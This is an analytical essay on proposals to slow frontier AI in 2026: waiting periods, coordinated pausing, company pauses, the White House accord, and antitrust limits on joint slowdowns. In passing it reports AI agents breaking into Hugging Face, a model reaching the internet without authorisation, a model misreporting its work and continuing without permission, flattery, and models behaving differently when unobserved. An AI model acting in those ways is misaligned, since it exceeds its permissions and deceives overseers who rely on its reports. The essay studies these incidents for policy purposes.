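A 60-day wait delays each new generation of models by less than 60 days, because researchers keep working with the previous model. Suppose research goes 1.5 times as fast with each new model as with the one before. In 60 days with the old model, researchers do what would have taken 40 days with the new one, so they lose 20 days. Over six generations they lose 120 days. With a 14-day wait, they lose fewer than five days each time, or 28 days in all.

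More detailed estimates are about the same size. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress to estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait would delay it by 37. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimated that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months.

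These estimates agree partly because they come from the same model, so they don't confirm each other. Lifland, who works at the AI Futures Project, also generously assumed that the wait would start in January 2027 and apply to every small improvement. If developers could avoid the wait by improving their models in small steps, the delay would be shorter.

Amodei has written that "an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk. His proposed 60-day wait would add only a few months unless the agency lengthened it considerably, and Anthropic's own 14-day version would add only about one month. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) describes the difference between the two waits as a sign of the pressure on companies to keep up, though Amodei says that Anthropic may extend its period. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much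 Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, writes that the inadequacy of the offer "very nearly makes me speechless". Even on his optimistic assumption that six more generations of Claude are to come, and even if each wait caused a full 14 days of delay, the total would be only 84 days.

Developers can also use a waiting period to look for faults, and a few weeks may help a lot. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days, or four weeks, is appropriate for most evaluation methods, according to *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*. METR received GPT-5 four weeks before its release in August 2025 and spent three of those weeks evaluating it. Anthropic's 14 days and Wang's initial 10 are too short for evaluations like these, but 60 days would be enough.

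Even 60 days might not be enough to reveal faults that appear only when many agents work together or a task runs for a long time. The behaviour behind the July break-in had been present for longer than that. Wang expects such problems to become more common and would lengthen the wait as they do.

### Is a model unfit for the public fit to build its successor?

Patel argues that if a company doesn't trust a model with the public, it should trust it even less to build the next one. If the company's monitoring can't catch the model helping someone make a bioweapon, he doubts it would catch a group of agents tampering with the next model's training data. He thinks a company that wants to use AI to build better AI has to solve all the safety problems of a public release anyway, as well as harder ones.

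This argument is persuasive when the fault is in how the model behaves. OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra because it misreported its work and continued without permission. A model with those faults could do more damage working on a training run than on a customer's spreadsheet, and researchers who believed its reports would build the next model on false results.

The argument is much weaker when the danger comes from the user. A model that follows every instruction may be reliable for honest researchers and still be disastrous in public. If one person in ten million would try to use AI for mass murder, there would be about ten among 100 million users. The chance of even one among 5,000 employees would be about 1 in 2,000, and a company can screen its staff. A public model also has to withstand people who try thousands of ways to get around its safeguards. Public release therefore poses some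 problems that internal research does not, contrary to Patel's claim.

*Beware delaying public deployment* partly accepts this objection. It considers delay helpful against misuse in the near term, but is less sure about the following years, because a public release also lets more people prepare defences. Whether delay helps may depend on the danger. Defending against biological weapons is probably harder than defending against hacking, but a developer can train a model to refuse biological requests without depriving many defenders of help.

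Patel argues that the public doesn't need exactly the same version. He would let Anthropic use Mythos for research if the public had Fable, its counterpart for general use. The public version could even refuse to do advanced AI research, so that foreign competitors couldn't use it to catch up. These differences would remove much of the misuse risk and reduce the help that a release gives to rivals, which *Beware delaying public deployment* describes as perhaps the biggest drawback of releasing models.

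But the exemptions also make the 90 days less informative. If the public version refuses to do AI research, public use reveals almost nothing about how the model behaves when it does. Yedidia (2026), in *Dwarkesh on public model release*, found Patel's essay very convincing overall but doubted that an uneventful public period would be good evidence that the model was safe to use for AI research. A sufficiently capable model might also behave well in public but differently when it controls its successor.

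Patel's rule would also give developers a reason to hurry. Their research would have to wait until the model had been public for 90 days, so each extra week spent on safeguards before release would delay the research by a week. Some companies would probably respond by investing more in safeguards, as Patel could argue, but others might just decide sooner that the safeguards were good enough.

A better rule would depend on why the developer is holding the model back. If the model deceives people or ignores their instructions, the developer should also keep it out of research until the problem is fixed. If the only worry is that outsiders would misuse it, internal use is easier to defend, as long as the weights are hard to steal. Developers would have an incentive to claim that misuse is the only worry, so someone outside the company would need to see the test results.

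## What have developers done and agreed so far?

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it, including Elon Musk and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio. They wanted every major developer to join a pause that outsiders could verify, and governments to impose one if the companies refused. The letter was not binding and covered only training, so OpenAI could have complied while still releasing GPT-4, with its faults, to any number of people.

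No major developer announced a pause. Google said in May that it was training its next flagship model, Gemini, and Musk launched xAI in July. But nobody released a model clearly better than GPT-4 in the six months after the letter, so someone who watched only the releases could have concluded that developers had paused. Models take months to train and test, so a change in the speed of training affects release dates only much later. This delay also makes it hard to judge the promises of 2026.

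Amodei, who now wants to slow AI down, still thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 because models were then too weak to act coherently on their own or to deceive anyone much. He compares studying their faults to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. That is a fair point about safety research, but companies and governments could also have used the proposed six-month pause to work out how to inspect training runs and agree on limits. They still lacked the tools for this in July 2026, when more than a thousand of the companies' staff asked for them.

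### The Seoul commitments

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and China's Zhipu AI. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, that would define how much risk from a model was intolerable. Each also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not bring the risk below that level.

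The promise covers both training and release, and a Chinese developer made it too. Its weakness is that each company sets its own threshold, decides for itself whether a model has crossed it, and faces no penalty for getting this wrong. Most of the leading American developers had published a framework by the Paris summit, but several other signatories missed that deadline.

A company can also rewrite its framework. In the *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, though it said it would announce any such change publicly. The clause protects OpenAI from being the only careful company, but it also means that one careless developer could lead the others to weaken their commitments.

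### A scheme for pausing together

Nothing in the Seoul commitments requires a company to react to what happens at another. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett had already proposed a scheme that would, in *Coordinated Pausing* (2023). It has five steps:

1. Developers or outside assessors test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer pauses certain research and development work.
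3. The other developers hear of the failure and pause related work of their own.
4. Researchers analyse the capability, and the developers put safeguards in place.
5. Each developer resumes the paused work only when it meets agreed safety thresholds.

If a test showed that one company's model could guide an amateur through making a pathogen, its competitors would also stop work on models likely to have the same ability. The first company would therefore lose much less ground to them by admitting the danger.

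Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of the scheme. In the loosest, pausing is voluntary and only public pressure holds developers to it. In another, developers agree with each other to pause. In a third, they all hire the same auditor and pause if any model fails the auditor's tests. In the last, the law requires both the tests and the pause. Alaga and Schuett consider the idea promising but see practical and legal obstacles, especially competition law.

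False alarms would delay every developer. If six developers each tested four models a year, and 5% of sound models failed by mistake, there would be 1.2 false alarms a year on average. If they all stopped for four weeks each time, the industry would lose almost five weeks a year. Developers would also be tempted to choose easy tests, since a failure would anger their competitors as well as delay their own work.

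The other difficulty is deciding which work is related. If different companies' models tend to share a dangerous ability, one failed test is a warning about all of them, and a joint pause is sensible. If the ability came from something specific to one company's training, the others would be stopping without a good reason. It may not be clear which is the case when the ability is discovered.

A dangerous capability triggers the scheme, which is meant for faults that could cause a catastrophe. It would not have applied to GPT-4o's flattery or Claude's misrouted requests. No group of frontier developers has publicly adopted it, but events in 2026 give some idea of how companies behave without it.

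### OpenAI stops its own training

OpenAI paused some of its work twice that year. On 18 August it announced a two-week pause of some of its reinforcement learning, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (2026). Four weeks earlier, it had disclosed that its agents were behind the break-in at Hugging Face.

In a second, broader pause from 20 September to 1 October, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk*. It did so because the internal model had reached the internet without permission, as Lotz (2026) notes in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*. OpenAI now runs frontier training without live internet access.

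The two pauses add up to 25 days, or about 7% of a year, and the first covered only some of the training. Neither stopped OpenAI from launching products, including GPT-6 Astra in September. On 29 September, while training of its strongest models was still halted, it presented what Basu calls a "sweeping slate of products" meant to make AI more persistent and independent.

In September, OpenAI found a problem, stopped, made repairs and restarted, much as in Alaga and Schuett's scheme. As far as outsiders know, no other developer stopped with it. A week earlier, Amodei had argued that every frontier company should behave as if the Hugging Face break-in had happened to it, because milder incidents had occurred across the industry, including at Anthropic. Anthropic first announced a delay of its own at the end of November, and said that no incident had caused it.

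### From a staff statement to a White House accord

The staff statement *Pacing the Frontier* appeared on 28 July, at first with 1,134 signatures. The signatories included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. They asked the US government to support an international effort to create the means of slowing down later, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet, as Stan (2026) explains in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*. Anthropic and OpenAI officially endorsed the statement, but this did not commit either company to any change in training, internal use or release.

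The signatories describe every company as "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration". People who run research at rival companies agreed on this, which supports the premise that slowing down alone puts a developer at a competitive disadvantage. However, the belief also suits a company that would prefer not to slow down. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, said he would like laboratories to start designing ways to coordinate voluntarily before the government got involved.

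On 12 September, Amodei published a plan with three steps:

1. Each frontier company admits embedded evaluators, who check whether it keeps its safety promises and report incidents.
2. Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones, chiefly China, as far as they can verify compliance.

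He made clear that pacing does not mean halting training. The plan bound only Anthropic and required it only to admit evaluators, which it has since begun to do. Evaluators can detect when a company breaks a promise to go slowly, but Anthropic had not yet made such a promise.

The plan may also gain less time than Amodei wants. He hopes for an extra year or two. But he warned that Chinese projects would pull ahead if the democracies slowed down by more than their lead over China, according to Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. Amodei puts that lead at rarely more than six to twelve months, as Parekh notes. An agreement among American companies could therefore barely provide one year. Any more time would have to come from an agreement with China or from a longer lead.

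The heads of competing laboratories responded within hours. Musk wrote "Dario is right", and Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier". Hassabis called the direction correct but said the details needed working through. According to Parekh, Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, disagreed. The endorsements included no dates, limits or penalties, so each company could carry on as before.

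David Sacks, who advises President Trump on AI, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, it would show that they were making "just another bid for regulatory capture", an attempt to get rules that suit them. The challenge was useful, but it was a poor test of sincerity, because a company in a prisoner's dilemma can sincerely want everyone to slow down and still have good reason not to go first.

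The White House then offered the companies a milder alternative, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI). Trump and representatives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it on 29 September. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers of control. A company should monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and an internal team should check that the monitoring works. An outside auditor should then assess the controls, and an independent committee of the board should oversee everyone involved. The companies also promised to ensure that their models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".

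None of these four layers limits how fast companies deploy models. A company that took them seriously might delay a release if an auditor found a problem, but they set no level of risk at which it would have to wait. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it creates no legal requirement. The companies agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and accepted that legislation might eventually make sense. Amodei told reporters the accord was only "a start", Basu writes, while Sacks presented it as the companies accepting responsibility for safety.

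The public may have wanted more than this. The Straits Times reports that 55% of respondents in a Reuters/Ipsos poll earlier that month said it would be good to slow AI development.

### The announcements of 30 November

Amodei published a second essay eleven weeks after his first. It outlined a federal law and listed things Anthropic was already doing.

The law would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. According to Parekh, they would have to assess the risks each time they began training a frontier model or using it internally, and disclose serious incidents. Government agencies or licensed testers could block both releases and internal training. Embedded evaluators would be compulsory, and developers would have to wait before using a new model to improve the next. The last principle is to block "the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds"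 unless safety and security have improved to match (quoted in Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*).

This proposal resembles the Seoul promise, except that someone outside the company could enforce it. It would also cover training, internal use and release, and no 2026 agreement covers all three. But it is only an outline of a law, and it binds nobody until Congress passes one. Amodei still rejects a complete halt to development, which he calls "both infeasible and undesirable".

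Anthropic has taken some measures on its own, without a law. It postponed pretraining, the first and largest phase of training, for its next generation of models from November to January at the earliest. It wants to use the time to better protect the models' weights and improve their alignment, and will extend the delay if it is dissatisfied with its progress. It also paused the general release of new frontier models until it has better classifiers, the software that detects attempts at misuse. Some launches slipped as a result, according to *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026). Anthropic also limits internal use through a 14-day wait.

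News reports tended to confuse these measures. Despite its headline, Nolan's *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (2026) describes a delay in training. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) covers the separate pause in releases. Postponing training delays a model that does not exist yet, whereas pausing general release keeps finished models from the public, though the company may go on using them.

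OpenAI published its proposal the same day. Altman and Brockman want "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people", and would allow progress past each limit only after a developer had shown that its safeguards were sufficient. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had called a week earlier for industry-wide limits based on a common measure called perplexity, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*.

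Under the proposal, a developer with inadequate safeguards would have to stop at the next threshold, so Stephen Downes, who writes about technology and education, was too harsh in calling it "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits". But he is right that limits which rise whenever the safeguards are good enough are not a permanent ceiling. How much they slowed developers would depend on how far apart the thresholds were and who judged the safeguards. The proposal limits how capable models become, so a developer below the limit could release its models as often and as widely as it does now.

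### The commitments compared

| Date | Parties | What is slowed | Trigger | Enforcement | What has happened since |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| March 2023: open letter | Addressed to all AI laboratories | Training of models more powerful than GPT-4 | None, since the pause was to start immediately | None, but an appeal to governments | No major developer announced a pause |
| May 2024: Seoul commitments | 16 companies at first | Development and deployment of models that are too risky | Thresholds that each company sets | Publicity | Many companies published frameworks, some of them late |
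| July 2026: *Pacing the Frontier* | 1,171 staff, with Anthropic's and OpenAI's support | Nothing yet | None | None | Several company heads called for pacing in September |
| August 2026: first pause | OpenAI | Some reinforcement learning, for two weeks | OpenAI's own decision | OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra came out in September |
| September 2026: second pause | OpenAI | Training and evaluation of its most capable models, for 11 days | A model's unauthorised internet access | OpenAI | Training resumed without live internet access |
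| 12 September 2026: three-step plan | Anthropic, with endorsements from Altman, Musk and Hassabis | Nothing yet, but the second step would limit progress | None so far | Embedded evaluators at Anthropic | Anthropic has begun working with evaluators |
| 29 September 2026: White House accord | Six companies and the president | Nothing directly | None | "Morally binding" | It remains voluntary |
| 30 November 2026: Anthropic's measures | Anthropic | The next pretraining run, general releases and some internal research | New frontier models, and Anthropic's view of its own safeguards | Anthropic | Some launches have slipped |
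| 30 November 2026: outline of a law | Companies at or near the frontier | Training, internal use and release | New frontier models and capability thresholds | Government or licensed testers | Still a proposal |
| 30 November 2026: limits on superintelligence | Proposed by OpenAI for all laboratories | Growth in capability | Successive capability thresholds | Still to be agreed | Still a proposal |

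### Who has changed what they do

Each row that records an actual delay involves only one company. OpenAI stopped training for a few weeks in total, and Anthropic has postponed a training run and some releases. OpenAI also cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, although this was a judgement about one model and not a commitment. The joint documents have led to frameworks, auditors and meetings, which may make AI safer, but no two companies have publicly agreed to delay anything together.

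Anthropic has also moved dozens of its technical staff from building more capable models to safety and security work, and more than 100 others, including several senior leaders, are following. This is stronger evidence of a changed priority than an essay, because it takes experienced people away from the work that gives the company its lead. The effect on the speed of development is hard to judge without knowing how many people still build more capable models, or how much of their work Claude now does.

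Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial" when American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If the leader is three months ahead, six weeks is almost half its lead. But a company that starts training a model six weeks late may finish less than six weeks late, because its researchers can keep improving their methods while they wait. If its computing power keeps growing, it can also train the model faster once it starts. The delay is also easy to reverse. Parekh notes that Amodei calls Anthropic's voluntary steps experiments rather than permanent commitments.

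Nolan reports that Anthropic's shares, which it had listed on 19 November, rose by about 7% when the market opened on the day of the announcement. If shareholders had expected the delay to ruin the company's position, the price should have fallen. The rise is some evidence against the premise that a developer that slows down alone will lose out to its competitors, but only for short delays. The evidence is also weak because it comes from one morning's trading, and the shares had fallen below their initial price the week before and may have been recovering for other reasons.

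The 14-day wait fell far short of what some of Anthropic's critics had demanded. On the day of the listing, more than 100 protesters outside its San Francisco headquarters had called for a ban on recursive self-improvement. Days before, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had declared that Anthropic was not a safe laboratory.

Hassabis and Musk, who also endorsed pacing in September, have not publicly matched these delays. According to Constantin, the day before Amodei's second essay, Google DeepMind credited a leap in the performance of its Gemini models to self-improvement, the process that Amodei wants to slow. The company broke no commitment, because Hassabis had endorsed the direction of Amodei's plan without promising to stop using self-improvement.

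### Have releases slowed since September?

The release dates show no clear slowdown. After GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and, in November, GPT-6.2 Astra. Anthropic announced two models that month, in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Google published its safety account of Gemini 4 Argon on 13 October.

These dates make it unlikely that the pace of releases halved, but a slowdown of a fifth could easily go unnoticed among so few releases. As a rough calculation, if a new frontier model normally appears every five weeks, the middle of the range in the forum post on slowdowns, the 79 days between Amodei's two essays should bring about 2.3 on average. At least three appeared, even without Google's model: GPT-6 Sol, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. If the pace had halved, and releases came at random times, the chance of seeing three or more would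 be only about 11%. The result also depends on counting GPT-6 Sol as a new frontier model, although it came out only weeks after GPT-6 Astra.

Some signs of slowing would not show up in a count of releases. OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk* that stricter requirements are delaying its releases, and the cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra is consistent with that. Anthropic's launches slipped too. But if a company never announced a launch date, there is no public record of the delay, so outsiders have to take the company's word for it.

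It is also unclear when Anthropic's pause in general releases began. Claude Fable 5.2 came out in November, so Anthropic either started the pause after that launch or made an exception for it. If the pause started afterwards, it had lasted less than a month when Amodei announced it, and the next few releases will give better evidence about it than the autumn's releases do.

Development appears to have been speeding up. Anthropic said in November that it had met its own threshold for AI dramatically accelerating its research. METR, in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. At that rate, six weeks of work followed by a complete six-week stop would still produce as much progress as twelve weeks at the earlier pace. Anthropic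 is postponing one training run rather than stopping all its research.

Rollout has stayed fast too. GPT-6 Astra reached paying customers within days, in the same month that Altman endorsed pacing, and no commitment prevented this. Anthropic postponed a training run, but a model that starts training in January will not reach the public until later in 2027, so its release date cannot yet show whether the delay lasted.

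## May competitors lawfully agree to slow down?

An agreement among frontier developers to slow down might be illegal. Competition law, called antitrust law in the United States, forbids rivals from making deals that leave their customers worse off. The main US rule is Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890, which prohibits agreements in restraint of trade.

Almost any contract restrains trade a little, so courts read Section 1 as a ban on unreasonable restraints only. They treat a few kinds of agreement as unlawful per se, which means that the companies' reasons don't matter. Fixing prices, rigging bids and dividing up customers all belong to this group. Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, which has three steps:

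1. The plaintiff shows that the agreement substantially harms competition.
2. The companies show that it also helps competition, for instance by making a better product possible.
3. The plaintiff can still win by showing that a milder agreement would have brought the same benefit.

If an agreement looks harmful on its face, a court may ask the companies to justify it without first requiring a detailed study of the market.

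A criminal court can fine a company up to 100 million dollars and imprison an executive for up to ten years, although prosecutors normally bring criminal charges only for price-fixing and similar schemes. AI companies are more likely to face lawsuits from customers, who can recover three times any loss they prove.

### Why a joint delay looks like a cartel

Suppose two companies each have a new model ready on 1 March. Neither wants to lose customers to the other, so both release at once. If they instead agree to wait until 1 June, their customers spend three more months paying for the old models, with no better alternative. The companies have agreed to withhold supply of the new product for those months, much as oil producers do when they agree to pump less.

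The prisoner's dilemma that advocates use to argue for coordination also describes a price-fixing cartel. If "go slow" becomes "charge a high price", each company is tempted to undercut the other, but both earn more if neither does. Antitrust law exists to keep companies from escaping that dilemma at their customers' expense. An AI company that says it would go faster without an agreement is admitting that the agreement restrains competition.

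The law protects competition to invent things as well as competition on price. In 1969, the US Department of Justice accused the four largest American carmakers of agreeing for years not to compete in developing and installing pollution controls. They settled the case without admitting the charge and promised not to make such agreements. AI companies that agreed to slow down would be holding back products they consider dangerous rather than equipment that protects the public, a difference that matters morally but may not help them much in court.

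### Safety as a defence

The ethics code of the National Society of Professional Engineers forbade members to discuss prices until a client had chosen an engineer. The society argued that engineers who competed on price would cut corners and endanger the public. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court refused to consider whether this was true. Congress had already decided in favour of competition when it passed the Sherman Act, so an industry that thought competition was bad for its own market had to make that argument to Congress and could not use it to defend a restraint in court.

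AI developers who agreed to wait because competition was making them careless would be using almost the same argument as the engineers.

The ruling leaves some room for safety rules. The Court accepted that ethical rules can sometimes help competition work, and it allowed the society to ask a lower court to approve a narrower rule against deceptively low bids. An agreement among AI developers to publish results from the same safety test might be lawful for a similar reason, because customers could compare models and developers could compete to be safer. An individual engineer could still refuse to quote a price under the ruling, just as a single AI company can decide on its own to delay a model.

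Whether developers can defend an agreement to slow down depends largely on whom the AI would harm. If a faulty model gives its own users dangerous medical advice, developers can argue that a common standard gives customers a better product, which is a benefit the rule of reason recognises. That argument is harder to make when the harm falls on those who bought nothing, such as Hugging Face in the July break-in. Preventing that harm is valuable, but it doesn't improve competition. The danger of a catastrophe, though the most serious reason to slow AI down, may therefore be among the weakest defences in an American antitrust case. A judge with strong evidence of such a danger might look for a way to distinguish it from the danger of badly designed bridges, but a company's lawyers could hardly count on that.

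### The European rule

The ban on anticompetitive agreements in Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union expressly covers those that limit "technical development". In 2021, the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW 875 million euros for colluding with Daimler to avoid competing on cleaner diesel exhausts. An agreement can escape the ban if it contributes to better production or to technical or economic progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, contains only indispensable restrictions, and leaves substantial competition. A deal covering every leading developer might well fail the last condition. But in 1999, the Commission exempted an agreement among makers of washing machines to stop selling their least efficient models. It abolished such individual exemptions in 2004, and its only soft safe harbour for standards agreed between competitors covers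 sustainability, according to *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026). AI companies would therefore have to judge for themselves whether their agreement met the conditions, and an American exemption wouldn't protect them in Europe.

### Which kinds of coordination are risky

| What the companies do | Legal risk in the United States | Main reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
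| Share findings about faults and attacks | Low | It helps each company improve its product, provided they don't also share prices or launch plans |
| Write common safety tests | Low to moderate | Customers can compare products, but the tests could be designed to shut out a rival |
| Delay separately, each for its own reasons | Low | There is no agreement, though earlier private talks could make it look as if there were |
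| Agree on a release date | High | Customers lose the chance to get the product sooner from a competitor |
| Agree on a cap on capability | High | The companies stop competing on the quality customers care about most |

In 2014, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission, which both enforce US antitrust law, said that companies could generally share technical information about cyberattacks without raising competition concerns. Sharing AI safety findings, such as a warning that a certain prompt makes models leak passwords, would be similar. The warning would be legally riskier if it also mentioned a launch planned for next month.

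Companies can use common tests to shut out rivals, even when the tests are about safety. In the dispute behind *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), makers of steel pipes for electrical wiring feared competition from plastic ones. They recruited 230 people to join the association that wrote a fire-safety code for buildings and to vote against plastic, and they won by 394 votes to 390. The Supreme Court refused to shield the largest steel-pipe maker from antitrust liability. A body that writes tests for AI therefore needs members who don't all make the same kind of product, and rules that keep one group from controlling the vote.

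An agreed cap could be harder to defend than an agreed release date because it may have no end, or easier because it leaves the companies free to compete on price, speed and design below the limit. It would also be easier to defend if it only required particular safeguards for models above a certain level, because a developer could then compete by building those safeguards sooner. OpenAI's November proposal for limits on superintelligence has this form. Even so, rivals would be deciding together when customers could have a better product.

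Hiring a common auditor, as in one version of Alaga and Schuett's pausing scheme, wouldn't necessarily avoid the problem. If each company promises the auditor that it will pause when a competitor's model fails, and makes that promise because the others have made it too, a court could find that they had agreed with each other through the auditor.

An agreement on rollout speed would fall between the clearly lawful and the clearly unlawful. If every developer promised to keep each new model at 1% of users for a week, they could still launch whenever they liked, but nearly all customers would wait a week longer. Developers have little reason to take this legal risk, since each can stage its releases without an agreement. The law is a much greater obstacle to a joint slowdown in development.

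### The request for an exemption

When Amodei called for pacing on 12 September, he asked the US government to mediate talks between the companies "or at least enable" them. He wanted a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes a much larger request, in which AI companies approached both Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would let them pursue a coordinated slowdown. A waiver that covered only safety conversations would be of little use to companies that then agreed to delay their models.

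If the Justice Department and the FTC grant a waiver, they promise not to sue, but customers still can. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), oil companies argued that federal officials had known of their scheme to support petrol prices. The Supreme Court said that even the officials' approval would not have given the companies immunity without authority from Congress. For the same reason, President Trump's signature on the White House accord wouldn't protect companies that used its regular meetings to agree on release dates.

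Earlier in 2026, before Amodei's essay, senators had secured a narrow antitrust exemption for AI companies in the annual defence bill, according to *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026). But Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican from Missouri, said at a hearing that "there is no world" in which he would agree to one. He argued that the companies could use it to collude and stifle competition.

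FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson was also doubtful, saying three days after Amodei's essay that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for an antitrust exemption and new regulations at the same time. He thought they wanted barriers to protect them from new competitors (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). Ferguson was giving his personal opinion and didn't name Anthropic. The administration later made much the same charge when it spoke of "moat-digging", a business term for building barriers against competitors.

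A post defending Anthropic's record, preserved by The Code/X Archive, answers that the company tries to design rules that slow the leaders and help smaller rivals. It cites California's AI safety law, SB 53, which it says completely exempts companies below a $500 million threshold. That slightly overstates the exemption, because smaller companies that train frontier models still have some duties under the law, though the heaviest fall on the largest companies.

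Whether an agreement would protect the leading companies from competition depends on its terms. If only the leaders slowed down, smaller companies could catch up. If the leaders also wrote safety standards that cost 200 million dollars a year to meet, a company with 50 billion dollars in revenue could easily afford them, while a start-up might have to close. The leaders could also save a lot of money on training if none of them had to match the others' next model. Ferguson's suspicion is therefore reasonable, but it supports examining the terms more than it supports refusing every exemption.

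Altman took a different position from Amodei. He welcomed federal safety requirements but wrote that OpenAI did not need "to wait for an anti-trust exemption or legislation" to begin. Constantin (2026) reports in *Sam Altman* that OpenAI was already writing safety cases before training runs it expected to increase capability significantly. OpenAI had also promised to match Anthropic by admitting independent evaluators.

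Altman is right that a company can do these things without an exemption, because it can do them alone. His claim would be weaker if he meant that OpenAI could, without legal risk, agree with its rivals to train more slowly. The limits he and Brockman proposed eleven weeks later would require such an agreement unless a government imposed them.

### The subscribers' lawsuit

Six days after Amodei's essay, four paying users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in federal court in northern California. They want to represent all paying subscribers in the country. Huamani reports that the plaintiffs claim the companies illegally agreed to slow development, and did so mostly on 12 September, when Altman, Musk and Hassabis publicly endorsed Amodei's proposals. The plaintiffs say that the coordination began to form with the staff statement in July, and that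 a slowdown would make their subscriptions less valuable.

The plaintiffs object to what they call a "shortcut", in which the companies replace individual responsibility with collective restraint. They don't object to a company slowing down by itself, or to companies asking the government for regulation or an exemption. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, also warned that AI "could kill us all" if private agreements between companies controlled its safety. His warning and his clients' complaint that they are getting worse AI could both be true, but the antitrust claim depends on the clients' complaint.

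The plaintiffs must show an agreement. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), customers accused regional telephone companies of agreeing to stay out of each other's territories. The Supreme Court dismissed the case because each company could have had its own reasons not to expand. The AI companies can argue that publicly endorsing an essay is even weaker evidence of an agreement, since the endorsements included no dates or limits.

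An older case helps the plaintiffs. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), the manager of a cinema chain sent eight film distributors the same letter, which named all eight and asked them to impose minimum ticket prices. The distributors largely complied, and the Court inferred an agreement without proof that they had spoken to one another. Amodei's essay was also an open invitation to a group of rivals, and three of them said yes within hours. But the distributors did what the letter asked, while the AI companies had not visibly slowed down together by the time of the lawsuit. OpenAI and Anthropic have since delayed some work, but separately and for their own reasons.

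Proving a loss may be harder still. If 10 million people pay 20 dollars a month and an agreement makes the service 5% less valuable to them, they lose 120 million dollars a year, and a court could award them triple that, or 360 million. But the plaintiffs sued within a week, before a slowdown could have affected their subscriptions, and the companies' releases since then show no clear slowdown. A subscriber who received GPT-6.2 Astra in November would have to show that something better would have arrived without the agreement.

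The four companies did not immediately comment on the lawsuit, and reports so far cover only its filing. Even if the lawsuit fails, it may discourage the companies from talking to each other, because emails about a joint delay would be valuable evidence in the next case. The FTC can also act without a completed agreement, as it has against companies that only invited their rivals to collude on prices.

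### Ways to make coordination lawful

The least drastic remedy is to ask the authorities in advance. The Justice Department tells companies in a business review letter whether it currently intends to challenge a plan they have described. The FTC can issue a similar advisory opinion. Such a letter would be useful for a plan to share safety findings or run common tests, but it doesn't bind customers who want to sue, and the department can change its position.

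For *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked antitrust experts what the law should do if AI companies agreed that safety required slowing or coordinating the rollout of new capabilities. Most opposed a formal exemption, though at least one was willing to consider it. The most common answer was that guidance from the authorities would help. One expert pointed to a long history of industries using safety to justify standards that restricted competition. Another, citing the engineers' case, doubted that courts could weigh safety against lost competition at all, and preferred guidance because it is easier to change than a law.

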